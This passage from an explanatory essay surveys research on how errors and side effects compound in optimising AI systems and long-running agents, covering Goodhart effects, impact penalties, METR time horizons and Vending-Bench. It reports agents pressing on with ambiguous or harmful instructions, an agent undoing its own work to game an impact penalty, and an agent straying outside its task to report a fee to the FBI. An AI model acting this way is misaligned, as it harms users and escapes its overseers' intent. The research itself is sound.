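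The case supports Landry's distinction better than his conclusion. Checking the bolts would have caught the fault whatever its cause, so Boeing did not need to model its workers' moods. After the accident, the US regulator grounded similar aircraft until airlines had inspected them, so people began measuring the variable they had missed. Landry argues that people gradually learn which factors matter in ordinary engineering, but that with an ASI the number of relevant unknown factors would never fall, because the system keeps learning and changing. He offers no measurement of this. A learning system would also discover existing unknowns while creating new ones, and the outcome depends on which happens faster and on whether the first failure of each kind is survivable.

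Landry also appeals to a mathematical theorem that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, and he takes alignment to be such a property. The theorem rules out a universal test, but it does not rule out proving what one particular program will do. Engineers can also use only programs whose behaviour they know how to check, although nobody knows whether an ASI could be such a program.

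The wider harms of the jets and ploughs in Petillo's examples raise the same problem. It's much harder to list everything a new technology alters than to measure an aircraft's position with a sensor.

Machine learning naturally produces models with the wrong variables. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) divides a trained model's shortfall into three kinds of error, none of which can be negative. Approximation error arises because the model cannot represent every function, optimisation error because training stops short of the best one it can represent, and estimation error because the training data are a finite sample of the world. Estimation error can put the wrong variable into a model. For instance, a program trained to recognise insects from photographs taken among leaves may have learned to recognise leaves instead, and it will then fail when an insect sits on an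 unusual background.

A model can make accurate predictions even when its world-model is oversimplified. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model on the orbits of planets until it predicted their positions well. When they then adapted it to predict the forces on the planets, they found that it did not apply Newton's laws and had learned some other way to continue the orbits. A system that relied on this model would have no warning of this until it used the model for something new.

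A powerful system may also change the variables that matter. For example, a recommendation service that learns people's tastes also shapes them, so its data describe a population that it is altering. Researchers call this performativity. Maier and colleagues expect it to intensify as AI systems gain influence, but they leave it out of their main argument because they consider the research too preliminary. Performativity can create harmful feedback. If a service shows people more of whatever they clicked on and they then click on it more, the prediction error that the service measures shrinks while people's tastes drift.

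### Choosing the best option selects for error

Model errors matter more in a system that optimises than in one that acts at random. Suppose an optimiser compares equally good options, and its score for each contains an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. It chooses the option with the highest score, which is the one it has overrated most. On average, it overrates that option by about 1.5 when there are 10 options, 2.5 when there are 100 and 3.2 when there are 1,000. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It occurs even if the scores are unbiased before the choice.

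Searching more can still be worthwhile. If the true values also vary with a standard deviation of 1, the best of 100 options has an expected score of about 3.5, of which half is real value and half is error. With 1,000 options the expected score is about 4.6, split the same way, so both the benefit and the disappointment grow. Smith and Winkler recommend pulling each score towards the average, and pulling less reliable scores harder. An option that scores 4 with an error of standard deviation 2 then has an expected value of 0.8, while one that scores 3 with an error of standard deviation 1 has an expected value of 1.5, so the optimiser should choose the second option despite its lower score.

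Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose the model scores each option at its true value, except that a flaw adds 10 points to one option in a hundred, regardless of merit. Any search that finds an overrated option will choose one.

| Options searched | Average true value of the choice, without the flaw | With the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.5 |

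With the flaw, searching 100 options gives a worse result than searching 10, even though the winning score is higher. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good guide once someone optimises for it. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can tell in advance when more optimisation will start to do harm, and conclude that developers need a fixed limit on how far they optimise general-purpose systems. Their argument is strongest where nobody can observe the true value. In the example, checking a few winning options would quickly expose the flaw, and the system could remove it.

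In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) modeled what happens to the variables that an objective leaves out. People in the model care about many attributes of the world, the machine's objective includes only some of them, and all the attributes draw on limited resources. They proved that under fairly general conditions, the machine will eventually sacrifice the omitted attributes for small gains in the others. Overall value then ends up lower than if the machine had stopped earlier, or even falls without limit.

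One example is a system that distributes 100 units of water. At first, 10 units go to crops, 50 stay in a river and 40 lie unused in a reservoir. The benefit of each use is the logarithm of the amount, so each extra unit helps less than the one before. The system measures only the crops.

| Water for crops | Water in the river | Measured score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
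| 50 | 50 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 90 | 10 | 4.5 | 6.8 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 | 4.6 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.0 |

At first the system does good because it uses water that was sitting unused. Once the reservoir is empty, every further gain requires taking water from the river. The final step raises the measured score by 0.01 but lowers true value by 4.6 units. A weak optimiser might have stopped near the second row, so the harm comes from pursuing an incomplete objective competently.

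The result depends on competition for resources. If the crops and the river drew on separate supplies, the system would have no reason to touch the river. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found that people can avoid the loss by revising the objective as the machine works. Somebody who notices the river falling from 50 to 40 can add it to the objective, which protects the remaining water. This feedback works if people or the system notice the neglected variable and add it before the damage becomes irreversible, and they have less time to do so when the optimiser is more capable.

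### Penalties for having an impact

Some researchers have tried to limit side effects without listing them, by penalising an AI system for changing the world more than its task requires. The system then maximises

task reward − λ × impact

where λ sets how cautious it should be. The difficulty lies in defining impact.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalize a system for making states harder or impossible to reach. They compare its actual state with a baseline in which it did nothing, and average the loss of reachability over all possible states. Suppose half of the possible states of a room contain an unbroken vase. A robot that smashes the vase makes all of these permanently unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5. A robot that moves a chair can put it back one step later. If each extra step reduces a state's reachability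 by 1 per cent, the penalty is at most about 0.01.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2020) introduced attainable utility preservation, which measures side effects as changes in the system's abilities instead of changes in the state of the world. The designer gives the system a set of auxiliary goals and penalises any action that changes how well the system could pursue them, compared with doing nothing. The penalty applies to gains as well as losses, so it also discourages the system from acquiring more power than the task needs.

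*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) later tested this method in SafeLife, a benchmark in which an agent has to complete tasks among moving patterns that it can easily destroy. With only one randomly generated auxiliary goal, the agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects. The designers did not have to specify which patterns mattered, so the result partly answers Landry. The method works when harm to the world also changes what the agent can do. But a side effect adds nothing to the penalty if it changes neither the agent's observations nor its abilities as its model represents them.

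Many small impacts can still add up. Suppose each action of the water system removes 0.1 per cent of the river's remaining flow, and a rule allows any action with an impact below 1 per cent. After 1,000 permitted actions, only 37 per cent of the flow is left. Penalising every action helps only if the penalty exceeds the reward for the action. A stepwise baseline makes the loss harder to see because it compares each action with doing nothing from the present state, which already includes the damage from earlier actions.

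Comparing the river with how it would have been if the system had never acted shows the whole loss, but this fixed baseline can also encourage a system to undo its own useful work. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the robot, so once the robot has its reward, it can reduce its measured impact by putting the vase back on the belt.

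Limits on individual subsystems have a similar gap. If a thousand pumps are each allowed to take 0.1 units of water from a river that holds 100, together they can empty it. A shared limit on the total would close the gap, but only if something measures the total and the designers know to include the river's water in it.

### Side effects of current agents

Researchers first measured the side effects of software-using AI agents with simulated tools. In *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*, Ruan and colleagues (2023) had one language model imitate tools such as email and banking programs while another tried to use them to carry out a user's instructions. The instructions left out details that a careful assistant would have asked about or checked. Over 144 test cases, an automatic evaluator found that even the safest agent acted in a potentially harmful way 23.9 per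 cent of the time. Human reviewers judged about two thirds of the failures to be realistic.

Shayegani and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!? Computer-Use Agents Exhibit Blind Goal-Directedness*, tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. The instructions in their 90 tasks were ambiguous, contradictory or harmful in context, so a sensible assistant would have stopped or asked. Nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, kept pursuing the goal in 80.8 per cent of cases on average. Prompting the agents to consider the context lowered the rate but left a substantial risk.

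Both teams chose tasks in which they expected failures, so the percentages do not measure how often agents cause side effects in everyday use. Developers have also since replaced the models the teams tested. The tests do not measure whether side effects compound, because each task starts in a fresh environment and an agent never has to work among the results of its mistakes on earlier tasks. To estimate a growth factor, researchers would have to leave the files deleted and the settings altered, give the agent hundreds of further tasks, and record whether its rate of new side effects rises.

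## Long chains of decisions in AI agents

Each step in a long task starts from the results of earlier steps, so researchers can use long tasks to test whether one mistake makes the next more likely. Most of the evidence comes from language-model agents, which act through tools such as a command line or a web browser.

### If errors were independent

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened earlier, and a single mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ. An agent that is 99 per cent reliable per step would complete a 100-step task about 37 per cent of the time.

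Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to give H, the number of steps an agent can complete with probability s:

H = ln s ÷ ln p

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80 per cent of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 | 223 |
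| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising an agent's accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 per cent would barely change its score on a test of single steps, but it would make the longest task it can manage ten times as long.

In this calculation, mistakes do not make later mistakes more likely. The hundredth step is as reliable as the first, and an agent that carried on after its mistakes would make about one per hundred steps. The success rate falls so fast because the calculation also assumes that one mistake ruins the task. If the agent noticed and repaired nine in ten mistakes, it would complete the 100 steps about 90 per cent of the time.

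### METR's time horizons

Real tasks do not divide into equal steps. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it, rather than by its number of steps. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure using 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning.

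| Model | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which used a larger suite of 228 tasks. The value for Opus 4.6 comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), and METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026. In METR's January figures, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute each later estimated the recent doubling time at about four months.

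The newest horizons are the least certain. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable because its suite has too few tasks that long. In March 2026 it also corrected its method, which lowered the values it had published in January for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The task length at which an agent achieves a high success rate, such as 95 per cent, is also hard to estimate because the result depends on a handful of failures on short tasks. Kwa and colleagues did not trust their data enough to give a 95 per cent estimate.

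The tasks are also easier in some ways than real work. A program can score each one, no other agents are involved, and resources are plentiful. When Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs, they found that newer agents adapted to their mistakes much better than older ones, which tended to repeat the action that had just failed. The newer agents still struggled where the environment gave no clear feedback.

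### The half-life model

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the arithmetic of independent errors to METR's data. Statisticians use the word hazard for the chance that something fails in the next moment, given that it has not failed yet. Ord supposed that each agent has a constant hazard per minute of human working time, just as a radioactive atom is equally likely to decay in the next minute however long it has already lasted. The 50 per cent horizon is then a half-life, h, and the chance of completing a task of length t is

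success = 2^(−t ÷ h)

An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. The model also predicts that every agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks about 0.32 times as long as its half-life, or 50 per cent horizon, because log₂(1 ÷ 0.8) is about 0.32.

The prediction was roughly right for the best model Ord had data on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. However, Kwa and colleagues reported that agents' 80 per cent horizons were generally 4 to 6 times shorter than their 50 per cent horizons, which gives ratios of 0.17 to 0.25. All of these ratios are below the predicted one.

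Claude Opus 4.5 was much further from the half-life model's prediction. On METR's original suite, it succeeded half the time on tasks 4 hours 49 minutes long, and 80 per cent of the time on tasks only 27 minutes long, a ratio of 0.09. The half-life model would have put the second figure at about 93 minutes. Opus 4.5 thus failed more often on short tasks than the half-life model would predict from its performance on long ones.

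One possible explanation is that the hazard falls as a task goes on, perhaps because an agent that has understood the task and survived the start is unlikely to fail later. Ord adopted this view in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a reanalysis of METR's data with a more flexible curve:

success = e^(−(t ÷ s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale and k sets the shape. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Estimates of k for AI agents clustered around 0.6, and the estimate for people was about 0.37. Newer models had lower hazards throughout a task, but k had hardly changed over the years.

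A k of 0.6 implies a ratio of 0.15, but matching the ratio for Opus 4.5 would require a k of about 0.48. Ord had expected the estimate for Opus 4.5 to be closer to the human one, and was puzzled that it was similar to those of other agents. He noted that the data for any single model are noisy, and that two curves that fit METR's data about equally well give 99 per cent horizons that differ by a factor of 20.

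### Differences between tasks

The low ratio may come entirely from differences between tasks, since two tasks that take a person equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on 40 per cent of tasks and 18 hours on the rest, with a constant hazard during each task.

| Kind of task | Success at 27 minutes | Success at 4 hours 49 minutes |
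|---|---|---|
| Hard for the agent (40% of tasks) | 54% | 0.1% |
| Easy for the agent (60% of tasks) | 98% | 83% |
| All tasks | 80% | 50% |

This reproduces both of Opus 4.5's horizons. The hazard seems to fall with task length because the agent fails most of the hard tasks at short lengths, so nearly all its successes at longer lengths are on easy tasks. Ord had already warned of this effect in a footnote to his first paper.

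Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that any curve of METR's type with a ratio below a quarter is compatible with hazards that stay constant, fall or rise during each task. More data of the same kind would not distinguish between these cases. The ratio for Opus 4.5 therefore disproves the idea that one half-life describes an agent on all tasks, but it does not show whether the agent's errors compound.

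Running each task several times can help show whether the hazard is constant, rising or falling. With a constant hazard, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind, because both require two hours without failure. With a rising hazard, two successes at one hour are more likely than one at two hours, because the risk of failure is higher in the second hour of the longer task than in the first. Zhao estimated how many times as long a task has to be for one success to be as likely as two successes at the original length. This ratio is 2 if the hazard is constant, more than 2 if it falls and less than 2 if it rises.

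For each of the five strongest models in METR's original data, including Opus 4.5, the whole 95 per cent confidence interval was below 2. In the larger suite, the median estimate for 20 models was about 1.6. No model had an interval entirely above 2 in any of the main analyses, so they don't support the view that the hazard falls. But the results from the larger suite were less stable. When Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with people, and not those with estimated times, none of the ten strongest models had an interval entirely below 2.

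Even the clearer result, a rising hazard, could have two explanations. Errors may compound, or longer tasks may be disproportionately difficult for agents in some other way, since a two-hour task is seldom a one-hour task with another hour of the same work added. The estimate also assumes that a task's relative difficulty does not depend on its length and that separate runs fail independently, and METR's data cannot confirm either assumption. Zhao concludes that researchers need to test the same task at several lengths.

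In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks by inserting steps that no agent could skip or by joining several tasks together. They collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. A language model sorted most of the failures into categories, after the researchers had checked its judgement against human labels on 40 runs. Poor planning and forgotten constraints made up a larger share of failures on long tasks, which suggests that added length often brings new demands, such as remembering an instruction from fifty steps ago. An agent's success rate would then fall faster than expected from independent errors, even if no mistake caused another.

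### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar situations

Theory suggests that one mistake will often make the next more likely. In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying an expert's demonstrations. A program that learns to drive this way is trained on many examples of driving in the middle of the lane, but few or none of returning from the edge of the road, because the expert seldom goes there. If the program drifts to the edge, it has few or no examples to follow and is more likely to make another mistake.

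Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose that the learner errs with probability ε per step in situations like the expert's, and that each wrong step costs 1. In the worst case, it never recovers from its first mistake and gets every later step wrong. A first mistake at step t of a task with T steps then costs T − t + 1, and adding up the possibilities gives

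expected cost ≤ ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ ½ × ε × T²

When ε is 0.1 per cent, the expected number of wrong steps is about 5 in a 100-step task and about 19 in a 200-step task, so doubling the length almost quadruples the errors. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the expected numbers would be 0.1 and 0.2.

The learner can avoid this growth by practising recovery. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed a method called DAgger, in which the learner acts, the expert records what it would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains again on all the data so far. After several rounds, the training data include the edge of the road. The expected cost is then roughly

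u × ε × T

where ε is now the learner's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert needs three steps to get back to the middle of the lane, u is about 3, and the expected cost of a 100-step task at the same error rate is 0.3. If the car has gone over a cliff, no expert can help. In that case u is as large as the number of steps left, and the cost can again grow with the square of T. What decides between the two kinds of growth is whether the learner can undo its mistakes and has learned how.

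Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that plain copying of an expert can keep error growth linear in the length of the run, without an expert on call during training. Their analysis assumes that the learner trains with the logarithmic loss, which developers also use to train language models to predict text, and that it can represent the expert's policy exactly. The number of complete demonstrations then limits the learner's chance of departing from the expert anywhere in a run, however long the run is. The paper also proves that, without further assumptions, having an expert correct the learner during training cannot improve on this.

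The condition that the learner can match the expert exactly is demanding, and systems smaller than the world they act on usually fail to meet it. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) shows that when no available policy matches the expert, the error from next-word prediction can again grow faster with length than the error of the best available policy. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that when machines learn how far to turn or how hard to push by copying an expert, their errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even if the physical system damps disturbances by itself and both the expert and the learner's policy are smooth. The result does not cover learners that practise, or demonstrations that include a wide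 enough range of situations.

These are mostly worst-case results, so they show what can happen to a learner but don't predict what will happen to a particular agent. Developers also now usually supplement imitation with reinforcement learning when they train language models. The model attempts tasks itself and training strengthens whatever led to success, which gives it practice in situations its own mistakes have created.

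### Models that read their own mistakes

A language model's earlier answers, including any mistakes, are part of the input for its next answer. Sinha and colleagues tested whether having earlier mistakes in the input causes further ones. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up that word's number and add it to a running total. The task needs no planning, and the models were almost perfect at lookups and additions when tested on each separately.

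Keeping the total was much harder. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so the decline meant that the models were making new errors more often.

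Accuracy could have fallen because the text was getting longer or because it contained more and more mistakes. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, controlled the share of errors in them, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, most models were less accurate than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further when the history contained more errors, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Larger models coped better with length, and some with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, but their accuracy still dropped as the share of errors rose.

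A simple model shows when this would run away. Let f be the share of past answers that are wrong, and suppose that

chance of an error = a + c × f

where a is the error rate with a clean history and c is the strength of self-conditioning. If c is below 1, the share of errors settles at a ÷ (1 − c). With a at 1 per cent, it settles at 2 per cent when c is 0.5 and at 10 per cent when c is 0.9. If c is 1 or more, it keeps rising until something else limits it. In the experiment, c corresponds to the slope of the error rate at turn 100 against the share of injected errors. Self-conditioning therefore always makes matters worse, but it leads to runaway failure only when it is strong enough.

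Reasoning before answering seemed to remove the effect. Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning first kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to aim for a correct result instead of continuing the text in the same style. Alternatively, the models may have been less exposed to the history, because the system deletes their earlier reasoning and they rarely referred to old answers. Asking models to check their previous total did not reliably help, but showing them only the most recent turns did. This works for a running total because the last answer contains all the information needed, but it would fail in a task that depends on information from much earlier turns.

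Reasoning also let models do far more work in a single turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, both with more than 600 billion parameters, could not reliably add more than six numbers at once. With reasoning, Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432 steps at a success rate of 80 per cent, and GPT-5 completed 2,176 at the same rate. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it would make about one every 10,000 steps.

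The experiment is strong evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers changed only the history and kept everything else the same. It is weaker evidence about agents at work, because the task is artificial and each answer is either right or wrong. When Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three more realistic tests, they judged that between 20 and 48 per cent resembled self-conditioning, with agents repeating earlier mistakes or misjudging their progress because of them. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective. Most leading agents now use reasoning models, and the experiment showed no sign that self-conditioning affects such models in its artificial task.

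Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tracked the effect of a single error. The small model Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning switched off, kept a ledger of 400 records and numbered each one. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one number in the model's history by 10, from step 100 onwards. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and was still 10 too high up to 20 steps later. When a reminder of the correct count preceded each later message, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in all 20 runs.

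In the error equation, the growth factor was 1 without the reminder and close to 0 with it. The model was also easy to disrupt. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, the count failed in every run.

In another part of the same experiment, the task became harder during the run, and an observer could easily mistake the resulting errors for compounding. The model also had to recognise records it had seen before, and its error rate at this rose from 0.19 per cent per step in the first half of the run to 1.1 per cent in the second. But repeats that came 5 or 40 steps after the original were no harder to recognise later. The increase came from repeats after 150 or 300 steps, which could occur only late, and from new records that the model wrongly took for old ones as the ledger filled up. Serval tested only one small model in this detail, so the numbers may not apply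 to others.

### Runs that go badly wrong

These experiments were too short to show what happens when an agent runs a project for months. Backlund and Petersson (2025) of Andon Labs simulated such a project in *Vending-Bench*. An agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine, ordering stock by email, setting prices and paying a $2 daily fee. A single run can involve more than 20 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Each decision is easy, but the agent has to keep track of its orders and money over a very long time.

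The results varied widely between runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished its five runs with an average of about $2,200 in cash and goods, but its worst run ended with $476, less than it started with. Every model had runs that went off course, often after a small error such as assuming that a delivery had already arrived. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the business as closed and tried to report the daily fee, which was still being charged, to the FBI as a crime. Models rarely recovered from such episodes. The breakdowns did not tend to begin when the model's memory for recent text filled up, so running out of memory doesn't explain them.

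This is the clearest example here of errors compounding in an agent. A false belief led to actions that made no sense, and the agent's explanations for the confusing results moved further from the truth. Five runs per model are too few to estimate how often this happens. Newer models have earned far more. Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year and also starts with $500. Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 ended it with an average of about $8,000, compared with about $5,000 for Opus 4.5. An average balance does not show how many runs failed this way, but an agent that often lost track of its business could hardly have earned so much.

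*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, calls independent errors "a useful null model", meaning a baseline for comparison that the evidence has not confirmed. The survey gives a central place to the ways real agents depart from this baseline. For example, some runs by coding agents show warning signs before they fail, and failures can cluster at one stage of a task. The survey concludes that runs either go well or go badly wrong, and that nobody can yet reliably predict which.

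Several separate studies show that errors are not independent. The evidence that runs split into two distinct groups is weaker, because it depends heavily on Vending-Bench. Most other tests could not have detected such a split, because they record only whether an agent passed or failed, which divides any set of runs into two groups. Vending-Bench measures success in dollars, so its results could have been spread evenly, but they were not. More tests with graded results would show whether the split is common.

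In *World Model Science*, a conference paper released in September 2026, Song and Cai (2027) make the more dramatic claim that the sizes of error cascades follow a power law, so very large ones would be much more common than independent errors could explain. They inferred each agent's apparent beliefs about its task from its actions, such as which orders it had already changed, and compared these beliefs with the true state at every step. They defined a cascade as an unbroken series of steps in which the difference stayed above a fixed threshold.

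The researchers' own checks weaken the evidence for cascades. In simulated customer service, errors came in longer bursts than independent errors at the same average rate would. But a power law with a cut-off at large sizes fitted better than a pure one, and so did a lognormal curve, which has no special connection with cascades. A two-state model, in which an agent that is wrong tends to stay wrong for a while, reproduced more of the clustering than independent errors did. Mistakes that persist, like the wrong count in the ledger, would create the same pattern without causing new mistakes. The largest cascade grew from 7 to 490 as the researchers lengthened a puzzle, but some of that growth was unavoidable because a cascade cannot outlast its task.

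Other results in the paper suggest that this growth has limits. When each step of the puzzle depended on one layer of earlier results, a small difference between two runs grew to an average of 0.12. With two layers it grew to about 1.9, roughly sixteen times as large, but it was no larger with four, six or eight layers, and it levelled off within about ten steps. In a simulated household, agents were more likely to abandon a mistaken belief (probability 0.97) than a correct one (0.82). In Vending-Bench, by contrast, agents that had gone wrong seldom recovered.

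The two tests differ in how quickly an agent gets evidence that a belief is false. An agent that opens the wrong cupboard sees at once that the cup isn't there, but one that misjudges a delivery date may find out only after several more decisions, and then has to work out which of its assumptions was wrong. Song and Cai also found that agents could keep taking valid actions after their picture of the whole task had become false, so checking each action separately would have missed the error.

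## How errors spread between subsystems

Most of the tests on long tasks followed one agent at a time. A large autonomous system would have many subsystems that rely on one another's results, so an error in one could reach others before anything corrected it.

### When a local fault stays local

Suppose a system has 10 components. At each step, every component clears its own error but first passes 8 per cent of it to each of the other nine. A fault of size 1 in one component then becomes a total error of 9 × 0.08 = 0.72, spread over the others. A step later the total is 0.72², or about 0.52, and it keeps shrinking. The error summed over all steps is

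1 + 0.72 + 0.72² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.72) ≈ 3.6

The connections therefore amplify the fault about 3.6 times, but it dies out. With n components that each pass a fraction c to every other, the rule is

growth factor = (n − 1) × c

With 20 components the factor is 19 × 0.08 = 1.52, and after ten steps the fault is 66 times its original size.

| Components | Fraction passed to each other component | Growth factor | Total error from a fault of 1 |
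|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 0.72 | 3.6 |
| 13 | 8% | 0.96 | 25 |
| 14 | 8% | 1.04 | grows without limit |
| 20 | 8% | 1.52 | grows without limit |
| 20, in groups of five | 8% inside the group, 1% outside | 0.47 | 1.9 |

Adding the fourteenth component makes errors grow instead of shrink, even though it is no worse than the other thirteen. This supports the argument, from the exchange with Petillo's commenters, that more components make a system harder to control. But the effect is smaller than the number of interactions suggests. Going from 10 components to 20 roughly quadruples the number of pairs, from 45 to 190, but only about doubles the growth factor, because an error can leave a component only through that component's own links.

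In the last row, twenty components in four groups of five, with weak links between the groups, damp a fault better than ten components that all share freely. A thousand components could have the same factor of 0.47 if each had four close partners and fifteen distant ones. Adding components makes control harder if they all stay connected to each other at the same strength, but it need not if the design limits what each component passes on. Damping inside each component matters too, because if each of the original ten also kept 30 per cent of its own error, the factor would be 1.02 and the fault would grow.

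Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, derive a similar rule for a false claim that passes between language-model agents. If every agent has k neighbours, the growth factor is

q × τ × k

where τ is how much each link exposes a neighbour to the claim and q is the chance that an exposed agent adopts it. If each agent instead has a fixed communication budget b and divides it among its neighbours, the factor is q × b, and the number of neighbours drops out.

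Cutting links also leaves agents with fewer ways to correct one another. Niu and colleagues consider 32 agents that are each right 65 per cent of the time on their own and decide by majority vote with their neighbours. To be right 90 per cent of the time, an agent needs 16 neighbours. With τ at 0.12 and q at one third, the growth factor is then 0.64, and it stays below 1 for up to 24 neighbours. With q at two thirds, it is 1.28 at 16 neighbours, so any network that reaches 90 per cent accuracy also lets errors spread. This assumes that the agents' opinions are independent. If they tend to make the same mistakes, they need more neighbours, or no number is enough.

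In a small experiment in the same paper, researchers planted a false claim in one of six copies of the model Grok 4.3 and counted how many of its neighbours accepted it. The average rose from 0.67 with two neighbours to 1.67 with five, a third of the neighbours each time. But the researchers had told each copy how reliable its own information and the incoming claim were, and the model followed those numbers in all 420 decisions. The result therefore confirms that acceptances rise in proportion to the number of neighbours when the acceptance rate is fixed, but it doesn't show how readily agents accept false claims in ordinary work. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) adds that an agent is more likely to adopt a claim after hearing it from several others, which this simple rule leaves out.

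A low growth factor also does not guarantee a small error. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) compared agents arranged in a chain, a star and a mesh. The chain had the lowest growth factor, exactly 1, but accumulated about twice as much error as the other two. Each agent in the chain added its own random deviation and nothing removed the earlier ones, so the errors added up without compounding.

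### Accidents that no single part causes

The coupling calculation assumes that somebody knows which components are connected. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow studied what happens when nobody does, and argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot readily see. Tight coupling means that one event follows another quickly, with little slack for anyone to step in or improvise.

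His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but closed valves blocked their flow. A relief valve opened as designed to lower the pressure in the reactor, then stuck open. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, because the light showed only the command sent to the valve and not its position. The operators believed the reactor had too much water, so they reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Each fault was minor and had a safeguard against it, but the combination misled the operators.

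In the calculation, tight coupling increases the fractions of error passed between subsystems, and interactive complexity means that nobody has a full list of those fractions. Perrow thought the remedies conflict, because tight coupling requires central control and rehearsed responses, while interactive complexity requires people on the spot who are free to investigate. He doubted that one organisation could do both.

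The main reply came from researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, who studied aircraft carriers, air-traffic control and electricity companies. They called these high-reliability organisations because serious accidents were very rare despite the dangerous, closely linked work. According to this research, such organisations switch between the two styles. Orders come down the hierarchy in routine work, but when something goes wrong, whoever knows most about the problem takes charge. On a carrier, even a junior sailor who sees a hazard can stop the landings. The organisations also train constantly, keep people and equipment in reserve, and reward staff for reporting their own mistakes.

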